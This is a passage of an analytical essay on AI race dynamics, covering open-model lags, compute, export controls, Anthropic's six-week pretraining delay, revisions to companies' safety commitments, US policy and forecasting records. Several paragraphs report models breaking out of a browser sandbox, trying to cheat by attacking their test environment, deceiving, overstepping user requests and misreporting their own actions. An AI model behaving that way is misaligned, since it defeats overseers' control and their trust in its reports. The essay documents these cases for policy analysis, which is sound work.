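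The gap is wider on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, sometimes by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate. In this comparison, the gap was smallest around the time R1 was released.

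The gap between open and closed models is also wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry at Epoch AI found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two studies used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap has started to grow again.

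GLM-5.3 could still do harm despite being half a year behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and working out which flaws they repaired.

Among models that people can use, it is settled that a few developers don't hold a lead of years. It is less clear how far ahead the companies' private models are, and Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier. The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, since Chinese companies can keep models private too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.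 That is longer than Raschka's three months, but at most half the lead people believed in 2024 that they had.

The leading American companies are even closer to each other. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index, a few weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. A company that wants to pause has to worry about its nearest rival, whichever country that rival is in.

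### The case that compute is the real lead

A country can have a short lead in models but a long one in chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that chips matter more and that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Bogaart and colleagues report a similar gap, with 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China.

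More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is consistent with the simple model Cotra used for Anthropic, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. With that advantage, a company that stopped for six weeks could make up the lost ground about seven weeks after restarting.

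Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies, including for defence against cyberattacks. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else.

This is a good argument about how much AI each side can use, but the record so far doesn't support its claim about research speed. If American companies did research nearly twice as fast, their lead should have grown by months every year. By Epoch AI's figures, it has gone from three months to four. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had.

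The most likely explanation is that copying saves followers most of the work. A follower knows which ideas succeeded, can read what the leaders publish, and can train on their models' answers, as MiniMax did with Claude's. Parrack accepts that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can erase it by distillation or theft. RAND studied the leading companies' security in 2024 and found that they weren't on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

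The leaders may still find an advantage that is harder to copy. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. If he is right, the gap should widen over the next year or two, but a change from three months to four is too small to show whether he is.

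China could also concentrate its chips in one project. If four American companies divided nine units of compute equally, each would have 2.25 units, while a Chinese project with all of China's compute would have one unit. Parrack considers this objection but still thinks the United States has room to slow down.

### What export controls can do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first rules. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Many people concluded that the controls had failed.

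That conclusion was premature. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so V3 was a poor test of what a Chinese company could do without them. DeepSeek itself named access to chips as a constraint. A company with more chips also gains more from the same efficient methods, so a large stock of chips is still useful even when a model can be trained cheaply.

Export controls look more useful for limiting how much AI a rival can run than for keeping it from ever having a given ability. A spy can steal a model in an afternoon, but not the data centres needed to run many copies of it. An economy or an army that wants to use AI everywhere needs those copies, though someone planning a single cyberattack may not.

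The controls also take years to have their full effect, as China's older chips wear out and fall behind. Anyone who expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 can't count on the full effect by then. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei nevertheless wants Washington to keep the controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China, and that he supports three bills on the subject: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

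In one respect, copying helps the plans that involve using up a lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down too, because it would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. A country that depends on copying can erase a lead quickly but will struggle to build its own. Suppose the leader stops for six months, and a rival three months behind keeps up the leader's old pace. The rival catches up after three months and ends up three months ahead. But if the rival can match that pace only by copying, and its own research goes at half the speed, it will slow down once it catches up and end up only six weeks ahead.

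### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, a leading developer, had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

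It is a fair test because Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model at the time. Six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's three-month lead over the best open model.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the six-week delay will have a tiny effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of its length.

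The estimate assumes that during the delay Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments, finding better algorithms and doing more reinforcement learning on existing models. When pretraining starts in January, the run will benefit from what they learned, which recovers most of the lost time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a limit on pretraining alone creates an overhang of unused methods instead of unused chips, and that somebody could steal those methods before the limit ends. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

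Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Its estimate also depends on other assumptions. In the group's model, compute grows at a fixed rate, and AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace (ronbodkin 2026, *AI Takeoff*). ronbodkin built a variant in which AI gets better much more slowly at judging whether a promising result will hold up in real use. In that variant, AI that outperforms the top human experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. The model is so sensitive to its assumptions that it is too imprecise to distinguish a delay of two days from one of ten, but it would have to be wrong by far more than that for the delay to postpone dangerous AI by anything like six weeks.

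Anthropic's other experiment is a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This looks shorter but would probably have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continues the wait throughout takeoff, it will delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The wait recurs with every new model, so it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

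These figures measure how long dangerous AI is delayed, which wasn't Anthropic's only aim. Six weeks of security work could be well worth having even if capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. But the low estimate also means that Anthropic gave up very little of its lead. If research continued and the next model arrives only a few days later than it would have, Amodei overstated the sacrifice.

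Some readers doubted that Anthropic was sacrificing anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that somebody inside would expose it. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing Anthropic's training schedule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed either way. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was now offering to slow to 85.

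Carelessness can also shrink a lead. Parrack notes that by October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that slows down to avoid such setbacks may lose no time overall.

### Would a leader stop?

Anthropic's caution is easier to understand as a bet. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the post, imagined a developer that gives AI an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose a pause would raise the first developer's chance to 90%, but might also let the rival win. If *q* is the added probability of losing the race, the pause is worth it only when

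90(1 − *q*) + 60*q* > 80

so *q* has to be below one-third. A developer two years ahead could easily accept a six-month pause on these terms. One that is three months ahead probably couldn't. Its rivals can make the same calculation, each with itself as the careful one.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

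OpenAI's charter had committed the company to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But the charter seems to assume that one project would get well ahead of the others. By late 2026 several companies, including OpenAI, could argue that they had an even chance of building AGI within two years. The charter doesn't say who should assist whom in that case, and OpenAI has gone on competing. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival that now competes for the same customers is careful enough to deserve help.

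How long a lead would have to be depends on how much time safety work needs. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches the critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that AI companies' plans to automate safety research will shorten this enough. Even one year is longer than any company's current lead over its nearest rival, so most of the extra time would have to come from competitors slowing down together.

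## 2023–2026: Would voluntary promises hold, and would governments act?

In 2023 and 2024, the leading plan for getting AI companies to slow down together relied on conditional promises rather than an immediate slowdown. Each company would promise to stop, or to add protections, if its models turned out to have a specified dangerous ability, and governments would later make the best of these promises compulsory. Anthropic made the first such promise in September 2023 and withdrew the central part of it in February 2026. The American government dropped its early approach to AI safety in 2025, then returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026.

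### The 2024 plan

*Have we already lost?*, a series of forum posts from April 2026, describes the plan its author believed in two years earlier. Under this plan, people in AI safety would gain time, mainly by getting companies to make conditional promises. They would use the time to develop AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, along with makeshift methods for keeping it under control. Then they would turn the AI's work into technical and political solutions that would still work for superintelligence. People had thought least about this last step, and many hoped to improvise it.

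The plan had four main assumptions:

- Nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for conditional promises that allowed pauses once the danger was plain.
- People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI.
- Makeshift methods could get useful work out of fairly weak AI, even if they would fail on superintelligence.
- People could define the technical problems well enough for AI to work on them, even if AI was only reliable where answers were easy to check.

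A reader objected that this had been the plan of one group, centred on the Berkeley research centre Constellation, and that others had worked to keep different plans alive. The reader is right, since MIRI was already campaigning for a worldwide shutdown, but many people worked on this plan. By the author's estimate, Anthropic employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation in 2024 and more than half of it by 2026, so many of the people best placed to hold the company to its promises were working for it.

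The technical assumptions have done better than the political one. In April 2026, three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, *Have we already lost?* said that makeshift alignment methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected, and that models' written reasoning was still honest enough to be useful for monitoring.

### How a conditional commitment works

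A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that ability, the company waits until certain safeguards are ready before releasing it or, for the most dangerous abilities, before any further training. People could support this without agreeing on when AI would become dangerous. Someone who expected no danger for thirty years could sign because they wouldn't expect the promise to delay any models until then.

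Tests have to come often enough to catch a dangerous ability before it does harm. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and at least every three months. It also wanted a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe if its effective compute grew sixfold. If the buffer was accurate, the next test would come before the model became dangerous, with a factor of 1.5 in effective compute to spare.

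A year later Anthropic couldn't show that it had this buffer. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and had no way to predict it confidently. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. These were small lapses, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. It responded by dropping the sixfold figure and lengthening the interval to six months.

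The results also became harder to interpret. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. A model with that ability would have crossed a threshold requiring the company to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control. But Anthropic added that confidently ruling out the ability was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one.

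Conditional commitments have worked better for adding safeguards than for stopping work. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger filters and security, as it had promised. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking such help would more likely get around the filters than steal the model. This is plausible, but a standard doesn't constrain a company much if the company can change it a week before having to meet it.

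### The pause clause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its safety procedures.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the American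 government to regulate.

Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them if rivals were careless. In the third version, it promises less but will do more if rivals are careful or if it is clearly ahead. Its strictest measures, such as security against theft by a hostile state, have become recommendations for the whole industry.

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development too for models with "Critical" capability. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development". OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, keep its safeguards better than the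 rival's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, puts less weight on pausing. In the 2025 version, general release of a dangerous model depends on an internal review of the case for its safety, and Google warns that it may not adopt the measures unless other developers adopt similar ones.

| Policy | When the company would stop | What would excuse it |
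|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its models outrun its safeguards | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Its models outrun its safeguards | A rival at or near the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its safety case is too weak, and it either has a clear lead or has only careful rivals | Losing the lead, or lacking evidence about rivals |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches Critical capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A rival's less protected model, on the conditions above |
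| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Internal reviewers reject the case for release | Other developers not adopting similar measures |

The remaining part of Anthropic's promise applies only to "highly capable" models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If progress normally multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled speed would multiply it by 81.

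METR's October assessment puts Anthropic close to this line. OpenAI's line is much further away, at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

Crossing the line might still not oblige Anthropic to stop. The first condition for stopping is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to imagine while OpenAI is level with Anthropic. The second is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case for its safety. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, all four would qualify only 41% of the time, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they did.

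### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk from everyone's AI is what matters. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

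The old policy also gave Anthropic a bad incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

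Others had believed that it would. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for tool AI in 2012, led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

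Anthropic has a decent defence based on the written text. It never refused a pause that the text required, and a footnote stated the exception. But the critics are right that the 2024 plan needed a promise outsiders could rely on. Those outsiders relied partly on what employees told them. As Williams and Freund point out, a pause would also have been a credible alarm that might have moved governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable won't have the same effect if the company carries on anyway.

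Anthropic now publishes such reports every three to six months. They cover some models it uses only internally and must explain why it went ahead. If it relies on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and an oversight trust must approve. Anthropic still mostly assesses itself, since outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report involves a highly capable model and is redacted too heavily for readers to judge the risk.

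### Models that companies held back

Companies have nevertheless held back models, sometimes when no rule required it. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company released a safer version in June. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and the February rewrite had removed the references to them.

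OpenAI's Astra is a better test of a conditional commitment because the company's framework did cover the danger. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and slowed the model's development. It had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes cutting the company's research systems off from the internet and having other AI systems monitor its models. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

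OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. While working for OpenAI's testers, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also gave models impossible or very hard tasks in a simulation that tempted them to cheat by attacking the systems around them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

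This was a success for the idea. OpenAI had written down a threshold in advance, found that a model might have crossed it, and slowed down at some disadvantage to itself. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. In 2025 it had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, and in August 2026 it was still planning a revision.

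The next model did worse. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Geo News (2026), in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, adds that the model had trouble reporting its own actions accurately.

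OpenAI's framework has no danger threshold for deception, but it does require safeguards against misalignment in models with dangerous cyber abilities, and honesty is one of those safeguards. The decision therefore fits the framework, even if nobody at OpenAI needed the framework to make it. OpenAI could also cancel the release without losing much, because it had released a leading model less than four weeks earlier. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

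One part of the question is therefore settled, because competition ended the strictest unilateral promise to pause before anyone tested it. Companies do sometimes hold back, though. They have delayed models for weeks and cancelled one outright, and Anthropic held back again when it put off its next pretraining run. No company has yet stopped for the many months that the 2024 plan was meant to gain, and nothing so far shows that one would.

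OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's view of the problem. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal for thresholds that all the leading companies would have to observe, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground.

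### SB 1047 and the end of the 2023 approach

Many people who supported conditional promises expected governments to take them over. In 2023 this looked likely. The Biden administration got seven companies to accept voluntary commitments in July and issued its executive order on AI in October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks like Anthropic's, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits.

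California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, follow it, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

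Donald Trump won the presidential election five weeks later and revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. His administration opposed much of what people in AI safety had worked for. In Dewar's terms, the assumption that the federal government would stay on its 2023 course was both load-bearing and vulnerable. Everyone knew the date on which it might fail, so planners had less excuse for missing this risk than for missing DeepSeek.

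But the plan's groundwork was still useful. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. California passed SB 53 that September, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Williams and Freund note that both laws and Europe's rules built on the companies' own frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million.

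This makes the promises somewhat more binding than they were in 2023, though a company can still revise its framework if it publishes its reasons. Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework alongside its RSP, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the new laws.

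### Public concern and the events of late 2026

Other plans assumed that neither voters nor officials would take much interest. Anthropic's February rewrite was partly based on that assumption. Karnofsky wrote at the time that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund replied that if Anthropic believed only regulation could solve the problem, it should have pushed harder for regulation.

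Seven months later, on September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Two weeks earlier, according to the Associated Press, Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". Officials were already working on a way to evaluate models before release. Axios reported in August that companies had seen an outline but didn't know how long a review would take or who would get access to the models.

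In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The outside audits address the complaint that companies assess themselves, but the agreement is still voluntary and doesn't commit any company to stop.

In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar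 had introduced a much stricter bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

The midterm elections that November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI didn't seem to have decided many votes. Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. He told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

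The public turned out to care about AI, but its concerns differ from those of AI safety researchers. *Have we already lost?* notes that Americans broadly supported SB 1047, and that their distrust of AI has more to do with jobs and electricity use than with catastrophe. Candidates in 2026 campaigned on job losses, power bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could satisfy many voters with these concerns by making data centres pay more for electricity, which wouldn't make any model safer. A commenter on the series worried that general hostility to AI could make laws about extreme risks harder to pass. It could also make them easier to pass, since politicians who want to be seen acting on AI need proposals, and those about extreme risks are already written.

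None of this is settled. American policy has changed direction twice since 2023, and the accord is less than three months old. Someone who planned for continued federal support in October 2023 would have been wrong within sixteen months, and someone who planned for continued federal indifference in February 2026 would have been wrong within eight. Plans that depend on Washington therefore need one version in case the government acts and another in case it doesn't. If Congress gives the government power to block dangerous training runs, Anthropic will lose its best reason for refusing to promise a pause, though its promise would matter much less by then.

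## Who foresaw the answers, and how plans were revised

American politics surprised nearly everyone who had planned around it. Specialists should have found the technical questions easier to predict, and several groups wrote down dated forecasts before the results were known.

### Three surveys of researchers

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The research group AI Impacts put nearly the same questions to researchers in 2022 and 2023. The answers appear in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,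 2024).

Each respondent matched three probabilities to three dates. The survey teams fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average curve reached 50%. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
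| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year, even though GPT-3 and the scaling laws appeared in that period. It then moved 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers as a group seem to have responded much more to products they could try than to published trends.

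The question's wording mattered even more. An occupation is made of tasks, so the dates in the last two columns should be close together, but they are between 69 and 104 years apart. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the whole change between 2016 and 2023, which was 14 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that used a lower threshold, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts warns against comparing most of that survey's results directly with the others.

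Narrower milestones are a better test because some have already been reached. In 2016 respondents expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. In 2023 respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Claude and Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. A strict reader might not count a proof with a human partner, but hardly anyone would now expect AI to take until 2050 to reach that milestone.

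Researchers were too optimistic about at least one task, folding laundry. In 2016 they expected a robot to do it as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by early 2022, but no robot could by then. Only 30 people answered that question and 45 answered the one about the Putnam, so neither forecast is precise.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. Their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and only 15% of the people they contacted in 2023 took part. But the averaged forecast that gave a 50% chance by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027. Anyone who used that forecast to justify a twenty-year plan ignored the 10% chance, which mattered most for the plan.

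### Olympiad gold by 2025

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about politics and economics. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. When the institute scored the early questions in 2025, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on standard AI tests, and that the superforecasters had done worse. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had little relation to how much long-run danger they expected.

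Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on the same event. In late 2021 they tried to find a question that would separate their views of takeoff, and had trouble because they both expected much the same things for the next few years. They settled on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

Yudkowsky won when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind took gold, but the result is only modest evidence in his favour. He had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. By the same reasoning, the result favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about seven to one, and Christiano over them by about three and a half to one. It gives little support to Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, because AI had come within a point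 of gold the year before, which looks more like the steady improvement Christiano expected than a sudden jump.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that figure in case progress had sped up.

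The following month, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. But Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

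One of Cotra's reasons was that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A month of programming is often a series of shorter jobs, whereas nobody would split the debugging of one failing test among several people. An agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage projects of almost any size by planning them and handing out the parts.

The January forecast now looks better than the revision. METR's November figure was 27 hours, and at METR's estimated doubling rate the horizon would reach about 35 hours by New Year. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the forecasts can't be compared with it directly, and the old tasks might have given a higher number. Although the revision seems to have gone too far, Cotra was right to publish it and the reasons for it, because most forecasters leave no record that would let anyone notice such a mistake.

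### Were the same people right twice?

The earlier disputes give a rough record for some of the best-known forecasters.

| Forecaster | Did well on | Did badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | General AI from known methods; gradual progress | Olympiad gold; slower growth after early investment |
| Yudkowsky | The pull towards agents; Olympiad gold | AI designed from first principles; a jump from one project |
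| Hanson | Gains spreading among competitors | The speed of change |
| Karnofsky | General ability without agency | Tools as the default |
| Marcus | The limits of pretraining alone; the usefulness of hybrids | Abstract reasoning without built-in symbols |

Nobody on this list was right about every question, though a longer list would probably include someone who was, by luck. If a hundred people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about five or six of them would have the impressive record of getting at least eight right.

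The questions also overlap. Someone who believed that deep learning would improve quickly would have done well on the questions about scaling, symbols, agents and the Olympiad. That belief was valuable, but it counts as one success rather than four, and it gives little indication of whether trained models will care about human values or whether companies will keep their promises.

Richard Ngo notes in *What just happened?* that Dario Amodei and Jan Leike correctly expected much faster progress than almost anyone else did, but both thought general AI would exist by now. Leike's six-year forecast ran out in 2025. Still, a planner at DeepMind in 2019 would have done better to listen to Leike than to nearly anyone else there.

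A track record is therefore most useful for checking a forecaster's reasons. Christiano's claim that mediocre AI researchers would come before great ones has held up, and it bears directly on what happens next. Correctly picking neural networks over some unknown design doesn't make his opinion of export controls more reliable.

### What people did when an assumption failed

Some organisations acknowledged that they had bet on the wrong answer and closed the work. MIRI ended most of its 2017 programme, and ARIA dropped its plan to train specialised AI. Cotra corrected a number in her forecast within weeks. Closing a research programme is more painful than changing a number on a blog, because people can lose their jobs.

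Others kept their original claim but changed its meaning. Marcus's claim of vindication over Claude Code depended on counting any system that runs code as partly symbolic. A reinterpretation can also be correct. MIRI's was partly correct in the dispute over human values, because the old texts did distinguish knowing human values from caring about them. Readers can test a reinterpretation by checking whether the distinction it relies on appears in something written before the result.

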